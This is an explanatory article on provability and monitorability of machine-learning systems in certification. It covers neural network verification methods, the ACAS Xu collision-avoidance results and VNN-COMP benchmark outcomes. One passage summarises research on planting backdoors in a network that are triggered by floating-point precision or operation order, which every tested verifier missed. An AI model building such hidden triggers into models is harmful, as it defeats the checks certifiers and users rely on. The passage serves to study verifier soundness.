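# Provability and Monitorability of AI Systems in Quality Assessment and Certification

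## What are provability and monitorability, and why do certifiers care about them?

Provability and monitorability affect how well certifiers can judge whether an artificial intelligence system is safe enough to enter service. Provability is the extent to which engineers can mathematically guarantee a set of properties of a learned system, which is one that gets its behaviour from data instead of from instructions that a programmer wrote. Monitorability is the extent to which a system, while running, provides information that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. Certification consists largely of showing that a system behaves well, and both properties limit how far anyone can show this, although neither makes the system behave well.

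Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, described certification as the evaluation of an applicant's argument that a system, including its architecture, settings and safeguards, complies with the regulatory requirements. The applicant has to convince an assessor, and the accepted way to do so is to follow a mature standard. Even an aircraft function that never fails cannot be certified if nobody can make this argument for it. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition of trustworthiness from a draft ISO standard that also requires verifiability, the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way".

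### A component with no design to check

With ordinary software, engineers write down what the system must do, divide each requirement into smaller ones, write code for the smallest, and test the code against the requirements it came from. An assessor can then trace any line of the program back to the requirement it was written to meet. An assessor cannot trace learned components this way because, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, developers infer the function from data instead of coding it from requirements.

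Most of these components are neural networks, which are functions made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes *Wx + b*, where *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a list of offsets. It usually then applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and offsets in small steps until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the outputs people assigned to them. A trained network can contain millions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

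*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains how this affects testing. The white paper came from the certification workgroup of DEEL, a French-Canadian research project on dependable and explainable learning, where engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railways worked with statisticians and computer scientists. Testers of conventional software count how many instructions, decisions or paths their tests have exercised. In a neural network, most inputs run the same code, so testing a single photograph can achieve nearly full coverage while giving the tester almost no information. Testing every input is also impossible, because there are roughly 10<sup>24,000</sup> different greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. For conventional software, testers reduce the number of tests by grouping inputs into classes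 whose members would all reveal the same fault, but nobody has a good way to define those classes when the input is a set of pixels.

The workgroup also looked for precedents among certified systems that pose similar difficulties. Kalman filters, which estimate an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, depend heavily on empirical data, as neural networks do. Authorities accept them under a standard written for that one function and based on precise statistical knowledge of satellite errors, gravity and the ionosphere. Certifying machine learning this way would require a new standard for every function. Complex commercial processors are also partly black boxes, and authorities accept them because they have been used for years in millions of devices. A network trained for one task on one type of aircraft has no such record. Delseny and colleagues concluded that the processor precedent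 hardly applies to machine learning, and they left open how much of the Kalman filter precedent does.

Before anything can be checked, both a proof and a monitor need a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. For many tasks given to neural networks, such as recognising a pedestrian, nobody can write such a statement in terms of pixels. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, suggest treating the training data as the detailed requirements. The system can then be traced back to documented requirements, but these examples don't specify what it must do with inputs that are not among them.

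Engineers can usually write down the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which the system should work, such as types of road, weather, and the presence of pedestrians or animals. Restricting the domain makes checking more tractable and gives words like "robust" a more definite meaning. But Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues observe in *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* that many AI prototypes come with no such description, or with a vague one that amounts to whatever the training data covered.

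### Provability, by design and after training

The definition of provability comes from Delseny and colleagues, who add that the degree of provability rises with the number of guaranteed properties. They accept any method with a mathematical basis, not only deductive proof, and they include bounds on how well a network will perform on data outside its training set.

Local robustness is the standard example of a property that one might want to guarantee. For a network *f*, an input *x* and a tolerance ε, it reads:

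‖*r*‖ < ε implies *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*)

In words, no change *r* smaller than ε alters the output. Because this statement covers infinitely many changed inputs, neither testing nor an attacker's failure to find a counterexample can establish it. Delseny and colleagues noted in 2021 that new attacks had broken each published defence against such changes within weeks.

A proof method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property it is given. An assessor needs soundness, because an unsound method's positive verdicts can't be relied on as evidence, but can do without completeness. A sound but incomplete method sometimes returns "unknown" for a true property, which means extra work and perhaps a redesign, but its positive verdicts are still valid.

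A property of a model can be guaranteed by design or after training. A guarantee by design is built into the model's structure or training, so the property holds before anyone checks the trained model. Establishing this guarantee requires showing that a design constraint implies the property and that the model obeys the constraint. A guarantee after training is proved for one trained model with its particular weights.

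A function is monotonic if its output never moves in the wrong direction as an input grows. An estimate of braking distance, for example, should not shrink when the landing speed rises. Engineers can choose a type of network that is monotonic whatever the training data, or they can train an unconstrained network and check it afterwards. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau et al., 2024) takes the second approach with a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. A constrained network keeps the guarantee after retraining as long as the constraint stays in place, whereas a proof about an unconstrained network no longer applies once its weights change.

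The literature uses "a priori" and "a posteriori" inconsistently. Delseny and colleagues use the end of training to separate "a priori" from "a posteriori" provability. For Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, all formal proof gives a priori guarantees, and experiments give a posteriori ones. A proof about a trained network is therefore a posteriori in the first document and a priori in the second, though both came out of French industrial research within about eighteen months of each other.

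### Monitorability

A runtime monitor observes a running system and raises an alarm when its behaviour is or may be wrong. Monitorability is high if some available signal reliably distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, even if no one has built a monitor yet.

The signal can come from inside the model, such as a confidence score or the pattern of activity in a layer. It can also come from the surrounding system, such as a second sensor or a physical limit that the output should stay within. Monitorability is therefore a property of the whole system more than of the network, and a team can improve it without changing the network's weights.

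Out-of-distribution detectors, a much-studied monitoring tool, alert the operator to inputs unlike those the model was trained on. They signal errors only indirectly, because networks misclassify many ordinary inputs and sometimes handle unusual ones correctly. Monitorability as defined here concerns errors, so a system whose unusual inputs are easy to detect may still be hard to monitor for errors.

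"Monitorability" has an older and narrower meaning in runtime verification, the field of *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*. There it describes a specification, and concerns whether watching a single execution is enough to tell if the specification holds.

### How the two terms entered the list

The DEEL workgroup began in April 2019 by asking which properties a machine-learning system should have to be certifiable. Its members had first hoped to trace how each engineering choice, down to the initial values of the weights, affects the safety of the whole system. They found this intractable because training is too opaque, so they settled for intermediate properties that would help a certification case. They called these high-level properties and considered them jointly necessary but not sufficient. The work covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service.

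The March 2021 white paper lists eight properties: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. Provability is not one of them, but the chapter on verifiability describes it as one of two ways to verify a learned system, along with testability. Monitorability has no entry of its own. The white paper treats detecting abnormal inputs and raising an alarm as a robustness problem.

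A year later Pagetti presented the white paper with eleven properties, adding repeatability, provability and monitorability as separate items to the earlier eight. The slides contain no definition of monitorability and no reason for the longer list. They are weak evidence that the group had changed its position, because it may have had several lists in circulation; it had already published a conference paper on the same challenges in 2020. Still, listing the properties separately makes sense. Proof and testing give such different kinds of assurance that a single score for "verifiability" would hide which of them an applicant had, and a monitor operates after verification has ended.

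The Confiance.ai programme uses the same vocabulary. IRT SystemX's *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024) describes the programme as the technological pillar of a French state initiative on securing and certifying AI, and the slides *An engineering platform for trustworthy AI* (2021) put its budget at 45 million euros over four years. A poster from the programme by Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues, *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms*, sorts two dozen attributes by engineering discipline. They include all eleven DEEL properties, some slightly renamed. The overlap is unsurprising because Juliette Mattioli of Thales, the poster's first author, had also reviewed the DEEL white paper.

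The poster lists provability under safety and cybersecurity, beside "Verifiability (test)". Verification there means only testing, and provability is a separate item at the same level. Monitorability is listed under software and system engineering, with maintainability and auditability. The two properties therefore fall to different specialists, which may partly explain why people who work on proofs and people who build monitors so often publish separately.

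In later Confiance.ai work, provability and monitorability are no longer top-level attributes. Awadid and colleagues give six broad attributes: data quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. They define operability partly by how easy a system is to monitor. They treat proof as a form of evidence. Each basic attribute needs something observable to assess it by, either a metric or an "expected proof", a phrase that probably covers documents and demonstrations as well as mathematics.

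### Characteristics of other characteristics

That last arrangement comes close to treating provability and monitorability as meta-characteristics, which describe how far a system's other characteristics can be shown to hold. Robustness and accuracy describe what a system does with its inputs. Provability describes what people can establish about them before the system runs, and monitorability describes what people can find out while it runs.

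The two levels do not always go together. A network may never change its answer under any small disturbance, yet be so large that every available method of proof runs out of time or returns "don't know". It is robust but, with present tools, unprovable. A network that outputs "no obstacle" for every image is useless, yet it satisfies the formula for local robustness at every input and for every ε, and the proof takes one line. Similarly, a system that errs once in ten thousand cases and gives no sign of it may be harder to certify than one that errs once in a hundred and always signals the error, provided that something safe can take over when the alarm sounds.

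The useless network also shows a weakness in measuring provability by the size of the set of guaranteed properties. By that measure, fifty proved trivial properties count for more than one proved safety requirement. The count is meaningful only relative to a specification that somebody has judged worth meeting, and that judgement cannot be derived mathematically.

Provability and monitorability matter most to certifiers under what Delseny and colleagues call property-based certification. Most current standards are process-based, meaning that an applicant gives assurance about the product by completing prescribed development steps. In property-based certification, the applicant instead demonstrates that the product itself has a fixed set of properties, so the certification case is limited by what the applicant can prove, test or monitor. Delseny and colleagues acknowledge that it is still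 an unsolved problem to show that the chosen properties together cover everything the certifier needs.

### Neighbouring terms, and a runway detector

Several other terms in this field also end in "-ability" and sound interchangeable. The table applies each term to an imaginary detector, a neural network that marks the four corners of the runway in images from an aircraft's camera during the approach. The specification requires each mark to lie within ten pixels of the true corner. The operational design domain is paved runways, in daylight, with at least five kilometres of visibility. Monitorability is used as defined above. The definition of observability comes from a list of properties in the TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), published through the European Defence Agency. The other definitions follow Delseny and colleagues.

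| Term | Meaning | In the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Ability to evaluate an implementation and determine whether it meets its requirements | Any acceptable check of the ten-pixel requirement, whatever the method |
| Testability | Extent to which testing can verify a set of properties | Engineers run the detector on 50,000 labelled approach images and count the misses |
| Provability | Extent to which mathematics can guarantee a set of properties | A proof that, on a given image, no brightness change of up to 5% moves a mark by more than two pixels |
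| Monitorability | Extent to which the running system provides information that separates correct from incorrect behaviour | The marks disagree with the runway position computed from satellite navigation whenever they are wrong |
| Observability | How well someone can infer internal states from external outputs | An engineer can work out from the marks and a confidence score what the inner layers computed |
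| Explainability | Extent to which people can understand the model's behaviour | A heat map shows that the marks depend on the painted runway threshold |
| Auditability | Extent to which an independent party can examine development and verification | Records show where each image came from, who labelled it and which version passed |

Testing and proof apply to different sets of images. The test result holds for the 50,000 images, which may span many airports and seasons, and can be extended statistically to others drawn in the same way. The proof holds for every brightness change in the stated range, including ones that no camera will ever record, but it does not apply to a runway absent from the image it started from. It also does not show that the original marks were right. If the network had placed a corner forty pixels off, the proof would guarantee that the corner stays close to forty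 pixels off.

Observability is the term most easily confused with monitorability. A recorder could store every number in every layer of the detector, making it fully observable, but the detector would be barely monitorable if those numbers looked much the same on good and bad approaches. The detector could also be monitorable without being observable, because the comparison with satellite navigation would still work if a supplier delivered the network as a sealed box.

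Explanations are of limited help in monitoring. A heat map centred on the runway threshold can reassure a pilot even though the detector's marks may be twenty pixels off. An alarm is useful without an explanation during the last minute of an approach, because the pilot only needs to know that the marks are wrong, and investigators can work out the reason later. Auditability is even less closely related to provability and monitorability. It concerns the records of how people built and checked the detector, and a team can keep perfect records without being able to prove anything about the detector itself.

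### Absent from the official lists

Neither provability nor monitorability has become a standard term. ISO/IEC 25059, the international quality model for AI systems, became a European standard in August 2024. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2024) lists the headings of its product quality model as user controllability, functional adaptability, functional correctness, robustness, transparency and intervenability. Intervenability depends on monitorability in practice, because an operator can intervene in time only if something indicates that intervention is needed.

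The defence list is much longer, with more than forty properties, but it omits provability, monitorability, verifiability and auditability. This is a little odd, because the TAID Working Group took its definition of specifiability from the DEEL white paper, which also defines provability. Parts of monitorability appear under other names. One proposed measure of reliability is the ability to identify data that differ significantly from the training data. Governability, a principle borrowed from NATO, includes the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch a system off. The list also defines observability but gives no metric for it.

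The list has no comparable set of substitutes for proof. The testability entry describes at length what testers should be able to control, and the robustness entry includes advice to introduce errors and simulate attacks. A supplier could mention a mathematical proof of robustness there, but the list provides no way to grade it above simulated attacks that happened to find nothing.

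## What can be proved about a neural network after it has been trained?

Once a network is trained, engineers can prove statements such as "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". The best current tools can prove or disprove most of the statements researchers have tested them on for networks with up to a few million weights, and some for a network with 138 million. The input sets are usually small, such as one photograph and all slightly altered copies of it. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, which the computer running the network does not perform.

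### The verification problem

Let *f* be the network, *D* a set of inputs and *P* a set of acceptable outputs, assuming that somebody can write *P* down. A verifier, which is a program that checks the network, has to establish that

*f*(*x*) lies in *P* for every *x* in *D*.

For local robustness, *D* is an image and all slightly altered copies of it, and *P* is the set of outputs that give the original class the highest score. *D* can also be a region that an engineer describes, such as every encounter in which another aircraft is far away and slow.

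Most verifiers look for a counterexample, an input in *D* whose output falls outside *P*. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier shows that the constraints describing a counterexample have no solution, it has proved the property. Results tables therefore list proofs as "UNSAT", for unsatisfiable, and counterexamples as "SAT". A verifier can also run out of time or return "unknown".

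A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how the methods differ:

*y* = ReLU(*x* + 1) − ReLU(*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1

The property to prove is *y* ≥ −0.5. Since *x* + 1 is never negative here, the first ReLU passes it on unchanged. When *x* is negative, the second ReLU outputs 0, so *y* = *x* + 1, which runs from 0 to 1. When *x* is positive, *y* = (*x* + 1) − *x* = 1. The true range of *y* is therefore 0 to 1, so the property holds.

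### Why ReLUs make the problem hard

A network without ReLUs would be a linear function, and a computer could search for a counterexample quickly by solving a linear program. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, outputting zero. Once every state is fixed, the network is linear again, but *n* ReLUs have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of states, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 ReLUs.

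No known method avoids this growth in every case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known method always finds them quickly. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them.

Their proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU evaluates a clause with inputs *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and *q*<sub>3</sub>:

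1 − ReLU(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>2</sub> − *q*<sub>3</sub>)

The result is 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network computes "not *q*" as 1 − *q*. It adds up the results, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach that total would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction must also rule out values such as 0.5. The extra part meant to do this in the paper's appendix does not work as written, because it outputs 0, an allowed value, when *x* = 0.5. The theorem still holds, because a small repair is to use the condition *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) = 0, which for *x* between 0 and 1 is true only at 0 and 1.

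NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many particular networks are much easier to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four of the 13 competing tools solved the problems for all 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

### Exact search

The most direct method is to check the states of the ReLUs case by case. In the small example, a counterexample needs *y* < −0.5. If *x* is negative, *y* = *x* + 1, so *x* would have to be below −1.5, which is out of range. If *x* is positive, *y* = 1. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property is proved.

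Mixed-integer programming leaves the case analysis to a general-purpose optimiser. For a ReLU with input *z* and output *r*, the engineer adds a switch *b* that must be 0 or 1, and a constant *M* larger than any value that can occur:

*r* ≥ 0, |*z* − *r*| ≤ *M*(1 − *b*), *r* ≤ *Mb*, *z* ≤ *Mb*

These constraints force *r* = *z* when *b* = 1 (the active state), and *r* = 0 and *z* ≤ 0 when *b* = 0 (the inactive state).

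Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, and delays choosing between a ReLU's states for as long as possible. Each ReLU gets one variable for its input and another for its output, and the two may temporarily be inconsistent. The search repeatedly picks a variable that is out of bounds, or a ReLU whose output doesn't match its input, and corrects it.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network that returns inputs between 0 and 1 unchanged. They check whether its output can be at least 0.5. The search starts with all variables at zero and raises the output to 0.5, which requires one ReLU to output 0.5 while its input is still 0. The search then raises that ReLU's input to 0.5, followed by the network's input. Every constraint now holds, so the search has found a solution without trying both states of any ReLU.

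If Reluplex corrects the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem in two, one part for each state of that ReLU. Each split narrows the ranges of other variables, which often determines the states of other ReLUs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often determined the rest. They compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three almost at once and ran out of time on the other five, apparently whenever it had to split cases.

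### Bounding all inputs at once

Abstract interpretation follows the whole input set through the network instead of searching for a single bad input. It replaces the set with a simple shape that contains it, and after each layer computes a new shape containing every value that layer could produce. If the final shape lies inside *P*, the property is proved. If part of it lies outside, the answer is "unknown", because the network may never produce an output in that part. The method is sound, but it is incomplete because it can fail to prove a true property.

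The simplest shape is a box, with one interval for each number. In the example, ReLU(*x* + 1) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the intervals gives −1 to 2 for *y*, which is too wide to prove *y* ≥ −0.5. The lower bound of −1 would require *x* = −1 in the first ReLU and *x* = 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it doesn't record that both ReLUs depend on the same *x*.

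Zonotopes, which are stretched and sheared boxes, keep part of this connection by writing each value as a weighted sum of shared unknowns. In the example, they give a range of 0 to 1.5.

Linear bound propagation keeps more of it. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries these lines through the network as formulas in the original input. Suppose the ReLU's input *z* can lie anywhere from *l*, which is negative, to *u*, which is positive. Then

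α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

In the example, the upper line for ReLU(*x*) is (*x* + 1)/2, so *y* ≥ (*x* + 1) − (*x* + 1)/2 = (*x* + 1)/2. This is never negative, which proves the property without case analysis. For the upper bound, choosing α = 1 gives *y* ≤ (*x* + 1) − *x* = 1. These bounds match the true range exactly. A poor slope gives worse bounds (α = 0 only shows that *y* ≤ 2), so current tools use gradient ascent to search for good slopes.

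Linear bounds aren't always exact. If *x* ranges from −2 to 2, the true range of *y* is still 0 to 1, but even the best slopes give −0.5 to 1.5. At *x* = −1, for example, the bounds allow the second ReLU to output 0.5, although ReLU(−1) is 0.

Better lines for the individual ReLUs would not help. The lines with α = 0 and α = 1 and the upper line form a triangle, which is the smallest convex region (one without dents) that contains the ReLU's graph between *l* and *u*. Any method that relaxes each ReLU separately to a convex region therefore cannot prove *y* ≥ −0.25, although it is true. The problem usually gets worse in deep networks, because overly wide bounds in one layer produce larger triangles in the next. Some verifiers add cutting planes, extra constraints that can link several ReLUs.

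### Branch and bound

A verifier can also tighten the bounds by dividing the problem. Branch and bound first computes bounds on the whole problem that are quick to compute. If they fail to prove the property, it splits the problem into two parts, bounds each one, and continues until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

For the original range of −1 to 1, one split at *x* = 0 is enough even with plain intervals. On the left half, ReLU(*x* + 1) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(*x*) is 0, so *y* lies between 0 and 1. On the right half, ReLU(*x* + 1) lies between 1 and 2 and ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. The lower bound is 0 on both halves, which is above −0.5.

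| Method | Bounds on *y* for *x* from −1 to 1 | Bounds on *y* for *x* from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Intervals | −1 to 2 | −2 to 3 |
| Zonotopes | 0 to 1.5 | −0.75 to 2 |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Intervals, one split at *x* = 0 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 3 |
| Linear bounds, one split at *x* = 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Splitting the input range works well for a network with five inputs. Image networks have thousands, so verifiers usually split on the state of a ReLU instead. If they split every uncertain ReLU, each remaining part is linear and they can solve it exactly. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, although it may need up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> parts for *n* uncertain ReLUs.

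α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, combines these techniques. The α stands for the optimised slopes, and the β for a way to include the splits in the bound calculation. The tool runs this calculation on graphics processors, adds cutting planes, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known test of these methods is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, five outputs, six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and about 13,000 weights and offsets.

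The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two speeds. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. A separate network handles each combination of the previous advice and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

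Katz and colleagues tested ten properties with Reluplex. Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
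| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timeout | – |
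| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in another network: "clear of conflict" | Proved | 6 hours |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 combinations of property and network in about ten days of computing. Two properties were false, for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also shown and which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The attempt to prove property 2 revealed a fault in the specification, which was too strict. The networks favour repeating the previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the developers judged this acceptable.

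Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs of one network. The proofs took much longer when the input values could change more. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds when each value could change by up to 0.01, and four hours when it could change by up to 0.1. Global robustness covers all inputs at once and requires comparing two copies of the network, which they managed only for small networks.

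The properties describe the advice in chosen regions of the input space. None of these results shows that following the advice prevents collisions, and Katz and colleagues left that verification to future work.

Verification has become far faster since then. VNN-COMP uses the same ten properties and applies the first four to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. In 2026, three tools solved all of them, including property 7, within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for 47. On the first 45 problems, which appear to be property 1, the verifier PyRAT took one to three seconds each. The hardware was also much newer, so better algorithms explain only part of the gain.

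### What current verifiers can settle

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 contained 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues also report results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples with a standard attack and otherwise tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, so most of the winner's proofs needed more than linear bounds alone.

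The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
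| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of proving properties of a network depends on more than its number of parameters. The transformers are tiny by current standards, yet the tools left more than a third of their problems unsolved, because transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear function than ReLU networks do. No tool proved anything about the road-sign networks, whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1. The 18 problems for the largest network range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, so its size alone doesn't indicate how much was proved.

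These percentages don't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a randomly chosen network. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excludes problems that a basic method could already solve. Elsewhere the proved claims are narrow, as in the moving-camera benchmark, where the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre.

Timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. One benchmark includes two networks trained for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Their certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves safe against every change of a stated size. The narrower network reached 66.0%, with timeouts on another 6.6% of images, and the wider one reached 60.3%, with timeouts on another 14.3%. The true figures could be as high as 72.6% for the narrower network and 74.6% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more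 robust.

*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri et al., 2025) contrasts such benchmarks with language models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters. It also notes that a model needs to be verified only once as long as it does not change. A proof that takes days may therefore be practical for an aircraft component whose weights stay fixed for years.

### When the verifier is wrong

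Verifiers are complicated programs, and eight of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 such answers because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and the winner one. These totals combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples, although only false proofs make a tool unsound.

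False proofs are also harder to detect. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers penalise a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner proved 123. ACT finished tenth overall. The benchmark's designers warn that it may fail to reveal unsound tools because they filtered out problems with known counterexamples. The competition accepted all 200 proofs without being able to confirm them, though ACT may have a better method for these networks.

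Two benchmarks address this weakness. One consists of the networks built from 3-SAT formulas, whose answers the designer knew beforehand. The other, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks have trouble finding. The winner's only error was on SoundnessBench.

Some entries do not aim for proof. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and reports "UNSAT" if that range looks safe. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". A tool can be reliable despite an unusual origin. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was mostly the work of an AI model. Its developers produced it with Claude Code in two months, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

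### Real numbers and the code that flies

Even a bug-free verifier can prove a property that holds for the mathematical network but not for the deployed program. The mathematical network uses real numbers, while the program uses floating-point numbers, which have limited digits and need rounding after almost every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> gives 0, because 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 has no exact representation and rounds back to 2<sup>24</sup>. In 64-bit arithmetic, the result is 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2<sup>24</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 gives 1 in both. Delseny and colleagues knew of such effects but excluded them from the scope of their white paper.

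Rounding can introduce errors in both the verifier and the deployed network. Reluplex, the verifier behind the original ACAS Xu results, uses floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It checks the accumulated error periodically and repairs its equations if the error exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues say that this does not guarantee soundness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims about a pretrained network.

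A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that its interval contains the exact result. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes such a mode, which runs only on CPUs and can be turned off for speed. The guarantee still applies to the network as computed with exact real numbers.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* how far the deployed network can depart from the mathematical one. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added neurons that compute sums like the one above. The result of such a sum depends on the machine's precision or order of operations, and a particular result activates a backdoor that changes the network's answers. In one version, accuracy was 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

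The researchers then ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks. Every configuration missed both the backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest of three backdoors triggered by the order of operations. The second result is weaker evidence, because that backdoor activated in none of the eight environments they tried. They still count it as a failure, because an engineer can rarely list every order of operations that a complex machine might use.

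These networks came from an attacker. In an honestly trained network, rounding will usually matter only when an output lies very close to the limit. Szász and colleagues also prove that interval bounds cover the deployed result if the machine always performs operations in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. An aircraft computer running one fixed program could meet this condition more easily than a graphics processor that adds numbers in a varying order. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known bound.

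The same gap has also affected the competition's scoring. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another disproved it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to satisfy the constraints exactly and recalculated the outputs with one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample's output met its constraints only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise another tool's proof. They acknowledge that their reference calculation also uses floating-point numbers.

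### Proofs that another program can check

Bugs in verifiers would matter less if the tools had to supply evidence for their proofs, as they already do for counterexamples. A proof-producing verifier records why no counterexample exists, and a much simpler program checks the record.

For the small example, the record would contain the split at *x* = 0 and a contradiction for each half. On the left half, a counterexample would need *y* = *x* + 1 and *y* < −0.5, so *x* < −1.5, which conflicts with *x* ≥ −1. On the right half, *y* = 1 conflicts with *y* < −0.5. The checker only has to confirm that the two halves cover the range and that the inequalities in each half conflict. It does not depend on how the verifier chose the split, so its code can be short enough for people to inspect. It can also use exact arithmetic because it does no searching.

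Records for real networks are much longer. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits to prove property 1 for 41 networks, an average of 37,000 per network. A record of these proofs would need a separate contradiction for every final part.

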